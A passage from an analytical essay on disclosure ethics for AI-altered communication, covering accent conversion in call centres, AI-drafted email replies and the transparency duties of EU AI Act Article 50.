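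No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Purcell and colleagues collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were in wide use. Guerouaou went to Japan in 2022 to study cultural differences, but interviewed researchers and artists instead of repeating the experiment. More recent research on related questions is less consistent on how people judge themselves and others. Guerouaou and colleagues found no difference, and the Americans in the second Purcell study were slightly more tolerant of others than of themselves. Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work* reports the opposite for generative AI at work, where people believed that they used it for inspiration while others used it to avoid doing the task.

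### Why acceptance doesn't settle the question

An average can't show whether a particular recipient would agree. Even with an average rating of 6.08 out of 9, many people may object to hidden voice filters, and they can't object if the sender doesn't tell them. Majorities can also be wrong about what they are entitled to demand. If most people wanted everyone who stammers to announce it, that would not create a duty to do so.

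Patients can be entitled to know that AI wrote a message from their doctor, even if knowing makes them less satisfied. Cavalier and colleagues had 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee judge replies to medical questions. Satisfaction was 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale when a notice named AI as the author than when there was no notice. Cavalier and colleagues argue that health systems should still include the notice, because patients have a right to relevant information about their care and already have less power than their doctors.

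Surveys still help predict what recipients will assume and which surprises they will resent. Acceptance of a practice can justify not disclosing it when the people affected understand it and could object. An interviewer who has never heard of gaze correction meets neither condition.

### A graded rule

The arguments above suggest three factors for deciding what recipients are owed. Reliance is how much the recipient will use the signal to judge something they have a legitimate reason to know. The stakes are what someone could lose if that judgement is wrong. The size of the change is how far the alteration could move the judgement, which may have little to do with how much of the picture or sound it affects.

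Very small changes to a voice can affect how experienced listeners judge it. Guerouaou (2024), in *L'objet « filtre vocal », du laboratoire à la clinique*, played pairs of recordings to 17 clinicians who treat post-traumatic stress disorder. Each pair contained one recording of a patient at the start of therapy and one of the same patient at the end. The clinicians correctly identified the later recording as the healthier one about 61% of the time. Guerouaou then changed the pitch of some recordings by roughly a semitone, which is hard to notice. Lowering the pitch of the early recordings made it hard for clinicians experienced in this therapy to tell them from the later ones. When Guerouaou raised the pitch of the later recordings the most, these clinicians tended to judge recovered patients as the sicker ones.

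The rule has four levels:

1. **Say nothing** if the recipient has no legitimate reason to rely on the signal, or if the alteration only repairs a fault of the equipment.
2. **Give a general notice** if the recipient may rely on the signal but little depends on it. A casual mention or a meeting-wide rule is enough.
3. **Give a specific notice before the recipient decides** if the alteration could change an important decision.
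4. **Turn the alteration off** if the recipient needs the original signal, because a notice can't bring it back.

At the second and third levels, the sender can choose the notice that reveals the least about them, as long as it corrects the false belief. Large changes don't require disclosure if nobody relies on them, as with the lawyer who appeared as a kitten.

In a chat with friends, light retouching belongs at the first level, unless the friends are calling because they are worried about someone. A filter that makes the voice cheerful might help the depressed patient in the vignette enjoy more company, but the relatives could miss signs that the patient was getting worse. At least one of them should know about the filter.

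On a **video date**, people use smiles to judge whether the other person likes them, and the speed-dating experiment showed that software can change that judgement. Someone who uses an expression filter should say so before the other person becomes attached, or turn it off. Light retouching needs at most a casual mention before they meet in person. A person whose software hides a stammer or a scar can choose when to talk about it, because nobody is entitled to know their medical history on a first date.

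In a medical consultation, patients should turn off retouching and voice filters, because a doctor may use skin colour or tone of voice to judge how ill they are. If a patient can't communicate comfortably without a filter, the next best choice is to tell the doctor about it, and medical confidentiality makes this less risky than telling an employer. Doctors can smooth their own skin without mentioning it, but should disclose a filter that makes them sound more certain about a diagnosis than they are.

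The **job interview** needs a separate answer for each tool:

| Alteration | Legitimate reliance | Possible effect on the decision | What the applicant owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze correction while looking at the interviewer | Low | Small, and mostly a repair | Nothing |
| Gaze correction while reading notes | High, if the interviewer is testing unprepared answers | Large | A mention of the notes, or a setting that leaves the glances visible |
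| Retouching that hides a cold | Low | Small | Nothing |
| Accent conversion | High only for being understood at work | Large in a job with many calls | A specific notice if the job requires speaking without the converter, or if the employer would have to provide it |
| Thank-you note | Low, unless the job involves writing | Usually small | Nothing, unless the interviewer treats it as a writing sample |

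Accent conversion is the hardest of these because the same notice can give the employer information it needs and expose the applicant to prejudice. The employer has a claim to know whether customers will understand the applicant, but not where the applicant comes from. If the job involves meeting customers in person, the applicant should let the interviewer hear their unconverted voice before any offer. If all the work is on calls and the applicant can use their own converter, the interviewer has already heard roughly what customers will hear. The applicant can then wait for an offer before checking that the employer allows the software, but should check before accepting.

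## Judging accent alteration required by an employer

An employer may impose accent conversion on a call-centre agent, whereas the applicant in the interview example chose it. The employer then has obligations to both the agent and the customer, and a notice that helps the customer may make the agent's day worse.

### From a start-up to a parliamentary committee

Sanas, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched its accent software in August 2021 with $5.5 million from investors. Sanas (2021) said unfamiliar accents cause inefficiency and serious misunderstandings, and proposed the software for customer service, teaching and telemedicine. Its co-founder Shawn Zhang gives a more personal reason in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. A friend of Zhang's worked in a contact centre, where customers' complaints about his accent went into his performance reviews and lowered his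 pay.

By June 2022 the insurer Assurant was both a customer and an investor, according to AIwire (2022). In the public dispute that followed that summer, SFGATE's *Buzzy Silicon Valley startup wants to make the world sound whiter* (2022) put the main criticism in its headline. Chan (2022), in *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, describes a demonstration call from a man in Bangalore who switched the software on partway through. Chan could not tell the new accent from those of friends in Brooklyn until the word "technology" was stressed on the wrong syllable. Other critics called the product "racist software". The company's chief executive, Marty Massih Sarim, replied that the aim was to move attention from "how we speak, to what we say" (NBC Bay Area, *Silicon Valley Startup Sparks Controversy Over What Critics Call 'Racist Software'*, 2022).

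Call centres bought the software despite the dispute. Sanas says in *Everyone Deserves to be Understood* that 5,000 agents used it daily in 2023 and more than 30,000 had adopted it by the end of 2024. The Taipei Times reported that Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, began rolling it out to workers in India in early 2025. Teleperformance had invested $13 million in Sanas and become the exclusive reseller of the technology to its own clients, but it would not disclose which of them used it. Its deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, promised conversion "with zero latency", though Zhang puts the delay at 200 milliseconds.

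The Canadian dispute concerns Telus, one of the country's three biggest phone companies. Its subsidiary Telus Digital runs call centres for Telus and other businesses. In June 2025 Telus Digital announced a partnership with Tomato.ai, another maker of accent software, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. On 30 April 2026 Roch Leblanc of the union Unifor told a House of Commons committee that at least one of the three big companies was masking the accents of offshore agents. He said union members knew this because overseas agents had demonstrated the software on calls between staff, according to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026).

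Rogers and Bell said they did not use such software. It was less clear whether Telus used it on calls with customers. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won't* (2026), a summary of a Globe and Mail report, stated that Canadian customers heard the altered voices. Weekly Voice's *Telus Faces Scrutiny Over Artificial Intelligence Tool That Changes Call Centre Accents*, another summary of the same report, stated that a union president knew of its use between Canadian and overseas agents. Telus later told Canadian HR Reporter that the tool was "not currently" in use on calls with its Canadian subscribers, and promised customers clearer disclosure. That answer does not establish whether Telus had used the tool on those calls before, or whether Telus Digital uses it for other companies' customers.

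Telus does not seem to have published the promised notice by early December 2026. About 3,000 of its unionised workers ratified a new contract in the autumn. St. Pierre (2026), in *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS*, lists commitments on bringing work back to Canada and limits on GPS tracking of workers, but does not mention accents. The contract covers workers in four Canadian provinces, so it would not protect the offshore agents whose voices the software changes.

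### Clarity, shorter calls and less abuse

The companies argue that accent conversion helps everyone on the call because customers understand the agent the first time, calls are shorter, and agents suffer less abuse. Zhang says that Sanas' clients report fewer transfers and happier customers, and that agents who were sceptical at first usually change their minds. These are a vendor's claims, and the evidence about agents comes from surveys that their employers run.

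Telus Digital's *How AI-powered speech enhancement is transforming global contact centers* makes a similar case without measurements. It illustrates the benefits with an imaginary customer who can't follow an agent because of background noise and a poor connection, which are unrelated to the agent's accent.

Sanas and Tomato.ai both convert accents and remove background noise, so if calls get shorter after a company installs either product, the quieter line might be the reason. To separate the two effects, researchers could have listeners write down what agents said in three versions of the same calls: the original, one with the noise removed, and one with the noise removed and the accent converted. Only the difference between the last two would show what accent conversion adds. The calls should include names and account numbers, where a single wrong sound matters most.

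*Accentism for profit?*, by the linguists Babel and Cardoso, says decades of research have shown that how strong an accent seems is a poor guide to how well listeners understand the speaker. Agents in India or the Philippines may have spoken English from birth, and listeners get better at following an accent the more they hear it. Babel and Cardoso also note that there is no public sign of anyone using the software on a Newfoundland or French Québécois accent. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, raised a similar question about Australian and British accents with Global News, but granted that it is hard to get help from someone you can't understand.

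Conversion may still help a customer whose phone has stopped working and who needs to understand the agent now, not after months of practice with the accent. But these arguments count against converting the voice of every agent in a country. An employer that wants clearer calls could check which agents customers often ask to repeat themselves, and offer the software to those agents.

The argument about abuse is stronger. Several readers' comments under iPhone in Canada's article were openly hostile to Indians, which gives some idea of what agents may hear. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, told Canadian HR Reporter that the software might shield agents and make some of them more confident, though it would not reduce the prejudice. The software could also provoke abuse. According to Babel and Cardoso, agents have noticed that customers become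 abusive when the words don't match the accent and make it seem fake. Accent conversion doesn't change the words, so an agent might say "do the needful", a common phrase in Indian English, in an Ohio accent.

Employers can also protect agents without software. Zhang's friend lost pay because his employer counted complaints about his accent against him. Employers can leave such complaints out of performance reviews and let agents end abusive calls. But agents would still have to hear the insult first, which is a good reason to offer accent conversion to those who want it.

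Babel and Cardoso argue that the software discriminates against agents and misrepresents them to customers. They compare it to glasses that change the skin tone of everyone the wearer sees. The comparison fits when an employer makes agents use the software to suit customers' prejudices, but less well when an agent asks for it. Whether the agent had a choice therefore matters a great deal to the charge of discrimination. It doesn't affect the charge of misrepresentation, because the customer hears the same voice either way.

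### Three facts a customer might want to know

The Canadian dispute conflated three facts: that software has altered the agent's voice, where the agent works, and that the agent is human. Customers can't infer one from another. An agent in Winnipeg might use accent conversion, and an agent in Manila might have grown up with an American accent.

| Notice | What the customer learns | What it may cost the agent |
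|---|---|---|
| "Software may change our agents' accents" | The accent is no guide to the agent's origin, and an odd word may be the software's mistake | Customers may guess that the agent has a foreign accent, or suspect a machine |
| "This agent works in the Philippines" | Where the company has placed the work | Customers who resent offshoring may take it out on the agent |
| "You are speaking to a person" | Someone is there who can listen and use judgement | Very little, and some customers may be more polite |

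Telus promised to tell customers about "tools designed to improve voice clarity and transmission quality". That description also fits noise cancellation, which Telus uses on Canadian calls, so customers would not learn from it that an accent had been changed. Zhou Koval suggests a notice about "voice processing", modelled on the warning that a call is being recorded. Customers would not learn about the accent change from that notice either, though mentioning it would take only a word or two more.

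Which calls carry the notice also matters. Suppose 40% of a company's calls go overseas, and it converts the agents' accents on all of those calls and no others. If it plays the notice only on converted calls, every customer who hears it can work out that the agent is abroad. If it plays the notice on all calls, hearing it leaves the chance that the agent is abroad at 40%. Customers then can't tell whether software has altered their agent's voice, but they rarely need to know that on a call about a phone bill.

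Reevely (2026) reports in *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege* that the unions' main complaint is that masking keeps customers from realising that a company isn't hiring Canadians. Unaltered accents are not reliable evidence of an agent's location either, since many people in Canada have Indian or Filipino accents. Telling customers which country the agent is in would therefore inform them better than banning the software, which would leave them guessing.

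Customers can have good reasons to ask where an agent is located. Some want to support local jobs, and others may care which government could demand their data, a concern that union representatives also raised before the committee. The unions have an interest in the answer because their members compete with offshore agents for work, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong. Leblanc blamed automation and offshoring for the loss of more than 20,000 Canadian telecom jobs over 10 to 15 years.

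Telus Digital tells businesses that speech enhancement opens up "a wider array of cost-effective locations". This shows that the software can make offshoring easier, but not that companies use it to hide offshoring. A company accused of hiding it could respond by stating the agent's country in a recorded message before the call. Agents shouldn't have to announce or defend a location the company chose. At the very least, no employer should tell agents to deny where they are when a customer asks.

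Many customers care whether the agent is human. In a survey that Telus Digital cites, 46% of respondents said they would want to speak to a human if they could get customer service in only one way. Small errors like the one in "technology" could make a customer suspect that the agent is a machine, so agents using accent conversion may benefit from a notice that they are human.

New products make that notice harder to word. In October 2026, Sanas introduced Supervised AI, which has one person oversee up to four calls conducted by an AI system (Sanas, 2026). The supervisor can take over mid-call and later hand the call back, according to *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026). A message that a human is on the call could then be true even while the customer is talking to the AI. Customers need to be told whether a person or the AI is speaking, and when that changes.

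Leblanc asked that Canadians know when companies use AI. If a company said only "this call uses AI", customers might take a human agent for a chatbot and still learn nothing about the accent or the country. For an ordinary service call, a general notice about accents, the name of the country and a clear statement of who is speaking would cover all three concerns. Because a notice won't correct a number the software has garbled, a bank or clinic should also have agents repeat back amounts and doses.

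### What makes a worker's consent valid

Telling customers about the software does not make it fair to agents. Zhou Koval argues that agents should decide for themselves whether to use it, because some see their accent as part of their heritage while others feel anxious about it and would welcome a way to hide it. Zhang also favours letting people opt out after a pilot, which typically lasts 30 days, but acknowledges that some clients prefer to use the software for everyone.

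Workers need a real option to refuse before the employer has decided. Nathalie Blais of the Canadian Union of Public Employees told the committee that companies often deploy AI before the union hears of it. Representatives in British call centres described the same problem in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026). An employer that requires accent conversion should say so in the job advertisement, so that an applicant like the one in the interview example can decide before accepting. For existing staff, agreement means little if the only alternative is to resign. The employer could let them keep their own voice or move to written chat at the same pay.

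Agents who refuse must also not lose money, and ordinary performance targets make this difficult. As an invented example, suppose that calls take six minutes with the software and seven without it. In 420 minutes, an agent who uses the software can handle 70 calls, while one who refuses can handle 60. If the daily target is 65, the agent who refuses misses it every day, though no manager has decided to punish anyone. Vendors argue that the software does shorten calls. If so, agents who refuse it are at a disadvantage unless the employer adjusts the target. If not, the employer loses one of its main reasons for requiring the software.

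Automated scoring can add a less visible penalty. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that AI ratings of call sentiment can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Many suspected that accents affected the ratings, although managers and software suppliers said only the technical content counted. An employer that lets agents choose whether to use accent conversion should therefore test whether its scoring system gives the same call a lower mark in the agent's original accent.

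Employers can provide an off switch more easily than they can give agents control during a call. Sanas says that individual agents turn the software on and off, but Help Scout doubts that this happens in a typical call centre. Switching it off mid-call would also startle the customer, who would hear the accent change, as Chan did. It would be more practical to let agents choose before each call and listen to samples of their converted voice, which they can't hear while speaking. They should still be free to switch the software off during a call if it garbles a word. A customer who has already heard a notice about accents would find the change less strange.

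Agents also need to know what they are agreeing to. Zhang says that Sanas processes speech on the agent's laptop and never sends it to the company's servers, whereas Tomato.ai sends it through the cloud. With Sanas, agents can accept or refuse the new accent but can't pick a different voice.

Many call centres already put agents through accent training or have them adopt Western-sounding names, according to Babel and Cardoso. Using software takes less effort, but Help Scout points out that agents may miss training and practice that would help them in another job or country. Agents who rely on the software lose the converted accent when they leave the company that pays for it. Employers that switch from training to software should still offer training to agents who want it.

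## Judging replies written for the user

Accent conversion changes only how an agent sounds, whereas an email assistant supplies the words. Recipients infer more from a reply than its content. They take a quick reply as a sign that the sender was available and thought the matter worth an interruption, a warm one as a sign of goodwill, and a long, specific one as a sign that somebody spent time on it. A 150-word email takes almost four minutes to type at 40 words a minute, so it used to be fair evidence of that much attention, but an assistant can produce one in seconds.

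### From stock phrases to agents

Google's original Smart Reply selected replies from a stock of common phrases rather than composing them. It estimated whether an email suited a short answer, ranked the phrases by how likely each was as a response, and showed the user three different ones. For a proposed meeting time, these might be "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!", the examples in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020). By 2017, such replies made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*.

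Current assistants write new text for each email. Gmail's Suggested Replies search the user's other messages for details such as flight times and booking codes. Users can see which emails a suggestion drew on but can't change the list. Google's "Help me write" drafts from an instruction, such as the sample prompt "Write an apology to my child's teacher for their absence." Microsoft's Copilot can add meeting outcomes to an email. A detail from an earlier exchange or meeting used to show that the sender had been paying attention, but now the software may have found it.

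Some assistants also send the reply. Google designed its Gemini Spark agent to ask before sending an email, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's assistant Claude can send Gmail messages without asking. Users can require Claude to get their approval first, according to Vătu's *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026). Mail Agent, a Gmail add-on, likewise either answers automatically or prepares drafts for approval.

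These products cover four degrees of help:

| Degree | What the software does | What the reply still shows about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Fixes or polishes text that the user wrote | The user decided what to say and wrote an answer |
| Suggesting | Offers a few short replies | The user chose an answer |
| Drafting for review | Writes the whole reply and waits | The user approved an answer, perhaps after a glance |
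| Sending without review | Writes and sends the reply | The user set up the agent |

Gmail's Suggested Replies now fall between suggesting and drafting, because one tap produces a complete, personalised answer.

If software can send a reply before the user has seen it, the reply is not evidence of the user's attention. Without such software, someone has to take at least a small action between the question and the answer. An agent can reply even while the user is asleep. Out-of-office messages are also sent automatically, but the recipient can tell from them that nobody has read the email.

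Silence also becomes harder to interpret. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. The excuse may often be true, but the person hearing it will have no way to check.

Naming the product doesn't help the recipient much either, since Claude can work with or without the user's approval. "Written with AI" could describe anything from a corrected comma to an answer the user has never seen. A recipient who needs the user's attention will usually learn more from being told whether the user has read the message, whatever EU law requires of reviewed text and of agents.

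### How much a review changes

People who review a draft often leave it unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote a version from each writer's rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

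About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would think the writer was a native English speaker. In the interview example, the thank-you note could reinforce the impression that the converted accent has already made.

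Polishing also changed readers' impressions of the writer. The average shift was 10.5 points when the AI had only a rating to work from, and still 6 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it. This matters for tools such as Gmail's Proofread, because correction is a small intervention only if the software corrects only errors, and Proofread also suggests changes to tone and style, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*.

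In a follow-up experiment, warning writers about these effects did not make them edit more. The writers were expressing opinions to strangers on assigned topics, and people may take more care over a message to a friend. But the experiment shows that someone can sincerely approve a text that gives readers a different impression of them than their own words would have.

### What smart replies do to a conversation

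Hohenstein and colleagues tested smart replies in live text chats between 219 pairs of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair had to agree on three ways the marketplace could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers decided at random whether each person would see Google's suggested replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. Afterwards, participants rated their partners and guessed how often their partners had used smart replies.

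Participants with access to the suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The more participants thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly they considered that partner, and the more dominant. But actual use made partners seem more cooperative and friendlier. Both results are possible because participants' guesses were only loosely related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22).

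The evidence that suggested replies help is stronger than the evidence that suspecting their use does harm. The researchers randomly assigned who had the suggestions, so they could estimate the effect of using them by comparing people whose partners had them with people whose partners did not. But they did not randomly assign suspicion, so participants may have suspected software because they found a partner brusque, rather than disliking the partner because they suspected software.

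Senders gained goodwill from phrases they had chosen but not written, and their partners didn't know. That lack of disclosure is awkward, but it is hard to call it much of a deception when the phrase was "Sounds good!" and the sender agreed. Gaining goodwill this way would be more troubling if the sender had never read the conversation.

To study emotional tone, the researchers gave each of another 291 pairs either Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones such as "No you are not", or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions or only positive ones did. Google's suggestions did not make conversations reliably more positive than having none. When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, so the suggestions seem to have changed the tone mainly because people sent them.

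In the earlier chats, people whose partners used more smart replies typed slightly more positive messages themselves, which is some sign of a wider effect. But all these conversations were between strangers and lasted about seven minutes, so they are weak evidence about friends who exchange whole paragraphs that an assistant wrote.

### Apologies, thanks and effort

Recipients may judge an emotional message quite differently if they know AI helped with it. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which participants read about a conflict at work and an apology. When the person apologising had chosen to use AI tools, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive, even if that person had disclosed the tools voluntarily. Using only one of the three available tools did not have these effects, which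 suggests that people distinguish between getting help with an apology and delegating it to AI.

A later experiment with 464 participants, *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, also found that people considered human apologies more sincere than AI apologies. A warm tone made the human apologies more effective.

Learning that AI helped write a message could make people think the sender is cold, or it could give them less reason to think the sender is warm. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations with messages from a fictional friend called John. Some carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all of them, so only the label differed.

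In the first of two experiments, 119 participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of both, so a score of 0.5 means that the message gave no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. Without the label, apologies scored 0.75 and messages blaming the participant scored 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50.

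Another 280 participants rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly lowered the ratings for thanks and apologies, while the small rises for bragging and blame could be chance. When asked why John had used AI, participants most often said he needed help finding the words, and very few blamed his character. People who see the label therefore seem to withhold credit from the sender more than they condemn him. People can also judge the sender and the text differently, which may be why *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no effect on how people see the messages.

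Replies written with AI get less credit partly because they seem to take less effort. Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University and her colleagues had 208 participants write to a fictional friend, Taylor, about needing advice or support or about a birthday (The Lantern). Participants thought Taylor had made less effort if AI had helped with the answer, according to Ohio State's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023). But Ohio State's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports no significant difference between help from AI and help from another person. People seem to object to a friend handing over the work, whether to AI or to another person.

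Wei, Kang and Liu (2023), in *What if I Use Help for This?*, asked 114 people about 25 common activities in a friendship. The more sincere effort an activity seemed to require, the less appropriate participants found outside help, again whether the help came from AI or a person.

Most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), however, regarded another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, though a few called it a shortcut or perfunctory. One almost cried when she discovered her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her. But the mother had used AI to understand her daughter better, which takes more effort than sending a reply that AI drafted. The interviewees had all used AI for communication advice themselves, so they may have been unusually sympathetic.

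Recipients rarely know any of this when they read a message and, as mentioned earlier, tend to assume that a human wrote it. That finding comes from Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), in which 647 Americans read an email from "Alex", who was thanking a friend, applying for one of two jobs or giving feedback to a colleague. Participants learned that Alex had written it alone, that AI had generated all of it, that either was possible, or nothing at all. They then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score:

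| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either was possible | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

If people who are uncertain average the two known cases according to how likely they think each one is, the scores reveal how much they suspected AI:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%.

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI once in that time may have written dozens of other messages alone, so 20% of messages could even be too high. The experiment also tested only messages that Alex had either written entirely or left exactly as the AI drafted them. A draft that Alex had carefully revised might have lost less goodwill.

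### Three messages

Whether review is enough depends on what the recipient takes from the message. The table assumes that the sender doesn't mention AI.

| Message | Correcting | Suggesting | Drafting for review | Sending without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting time | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine if the agent checks the calendar and tells the user |
| Thank-you note after the interview | Fine, unless it serves as a writing sample | Fine, unless it serves as a writing sample | Fine, unless it serves as a writing sample | Misleading about interest |
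| Condolence to a friend | Fine | Too little | Fine only if the thoughts are the sender's own | Misleading about everything that matters |

Suppose a colleague asks whether Tuesday at three is convenient, and an AI tool writes the reply, "Tuesday works for me!" The colleague relies on the user to turn up and probably doesn't care who chose the words. Having the user review the reply is more than enough, and an agent that checks the calendar may be more reliable than a user answering from memory. The danger is that the agent agrees to a meeting and the user never finds out.

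If that happens, the colleague may blame the software. In an early experiment that Hancock and colleagues describe, people held their partners less responsible for a failed conversation when smart replies were involved. But the user chose to let the agent make appointments and should answer for them. An agent should also recognise when an email is about more than the appointment time. If the colleague writes "Tuesday at three? I should be out of hospital by then", a cheerful confirmation would suggest that the user had read the news and ignored it.

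An interviewer relies on a thank-you note mainly as a sign that the applicant still wants the job. If an AI assistant writes the note, the applicant can confirm that and check the facts by reading it once before sending, but this doesn't make the note evidence of effort or writing skill. Mentioning something the interviewer said would not prove much either if the assistant had access to a record of the meeting.

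If the interviewer may treat a follow-up note as a writing sample, the applicant should write it alone or say that an assistant drafted it. An agent that sends a note after every interview in the calendar could also mislead the interviewer, who may take it as a sign of continued interest when the applicant has already decided against the job.

A friend whose father has died learns little from the words "I'm so sorry", but values that someone stopped to think about them. A sender can read an AI draft in ten seconds and agree with every sentence, and the message will still suggest thought that never took place. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader of a letter of encouragement, just 30% of which came from AI, had wanted only "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

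Few people object to printed sympathy cards, which also contain a stranger's words. The recipient can see which words are printed and knows that the sender chose, signed and posted the card. But when an AI tool writes an email in the sender's style, the recipient can't tell from the email what the sender did and what the tool did.

People who are themselves grieving, or who are writing in a second language, may still need help. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of writing help among 401 people who were writing about gratitude, about half of them in letters to a particular person. One version of the software offered to complete their sentences when they paused for about a second. The other asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and left the writing to them.

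Compared with participants who got questions, those who got completions found the help easier to use, and their mood improved more. But those who got questions felt more strongly that the text was their own, and among those who got completions, the people who accepted more of them felt less ownership and control. The study did not measure what recipients thought, and it was about gratitude, which is easier to write about than death. Questions still seem better suited to a condolence, because the sender has to supply the memory of the friend's father and put it into words, though software can correct the grammar afterwards.

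The friend's own assistant could also make the message seem less genuine by summarising it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found highly emotional posts less genuine after a series of AI systems had rewritten them, with average ratings falling from 6.02 to 4.74. A single summary may have a smaller effect than repeated rewriting, but a mail program could avoid the problem by showing personal messages in full.

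Disclosure is a poor remedy when an AI assistant has written a condolence message. It would correct the false impression that the sender made an effort, but it would also show a grieving person that the sender made none. The sender would do better to write two plain sentences without the assistant.

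## Checking what the law requires

A friend may feel let down on learning that an AI assistant drafted a condolence, but the EU's AI Act doesn't oblige the sender to mention the draft. The same Act probably does oblige a company to tell customers when software converts its agents' accents. Both results follow from Article 50, which divides the Act's transparency duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally:

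- Providers of AI that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of AI that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, and offer a way to detect the mark.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to them.
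- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as some AI-written text published to inform the public.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this extension to marking, so companies have had to disclose deepfakes since August. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page for companies, describes the extension as if it also covered deployers.

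The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026. They show how regulators are likely to read Article 50, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The guidelines don't mention gaze correction or accent conversion, so anyone classifying these tools has to reason from the examples the Commission does give.

A mistake can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000.

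### Is the use purely personal?

People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity are not deployers and have no duties under Article 50. The European Commission gives as examples students who use AI to write homework and people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who uses AI to retouch their face on a video date has no duties under the article either.

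Professional activity covers anything that brings a regular economic benefit, and any other business, trade, occupational or freelance activity. A freelance designer who uses gaze correction while pitching to a client is therefore a deployer. When employees use gaze correction on their employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer. The Commission doesn't discuss employees who install the tool on their own initiative.

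It doesn't discuss job applicants either. The applicant in the interview example earns nothing from applying and represents no business, which suggests personal use. But a job interview is hardly "purely" personal, and a regulator could call it occupational. Someone looking for a first job can probably rely on the exemption more safely than a consultant who interviews for new contracts every month.

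The exemption applies only to the user. In the Commission's example, someone who puts AI-generated pictures of real people on a personal Christmas card doesn't have to label the card, but the software must still mark the pictures.

Companies can't avoid the duties by moving work abroad. A call centre in Manila that serves customers in Spain has to comply, because it knows people in the EU will hear the converted voices. If a phone company hires a contractor to run the call centre, the deployer is whoever decides whether and how to use the software. A phone company that orders accent conversion is probably the deployer, even though the contractor's staff operate the software.

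### Standard editing or a substantial alteration?

Providers don't have to mark output when their software only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission considers a change substantial if it affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. Its examples include:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Minor colour correction, lightening or darkening | Extreme changes to light or colour that alter the message |
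| Removing red-eye, blurring faces or hiding a background | Replacing a face, substantially modifying it, or changing skin colour or body shape |
| Reducing noise | Synthesising realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Correcting grammar and lightly polishing text | Rewriting text so that its style, structure and meaning change |

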